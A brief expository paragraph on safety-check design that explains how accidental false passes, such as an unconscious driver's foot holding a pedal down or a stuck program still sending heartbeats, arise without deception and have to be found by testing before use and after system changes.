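Making deception harder doesn't prevent accidental false passes, because no one is choosing to fake the signal. An unconscious driver's foot can hold a pedal down, and a stuck program can keep sending its heartbeat. The designer has to find such false passes by testing, before the check goes into use and again whenever the system changes.
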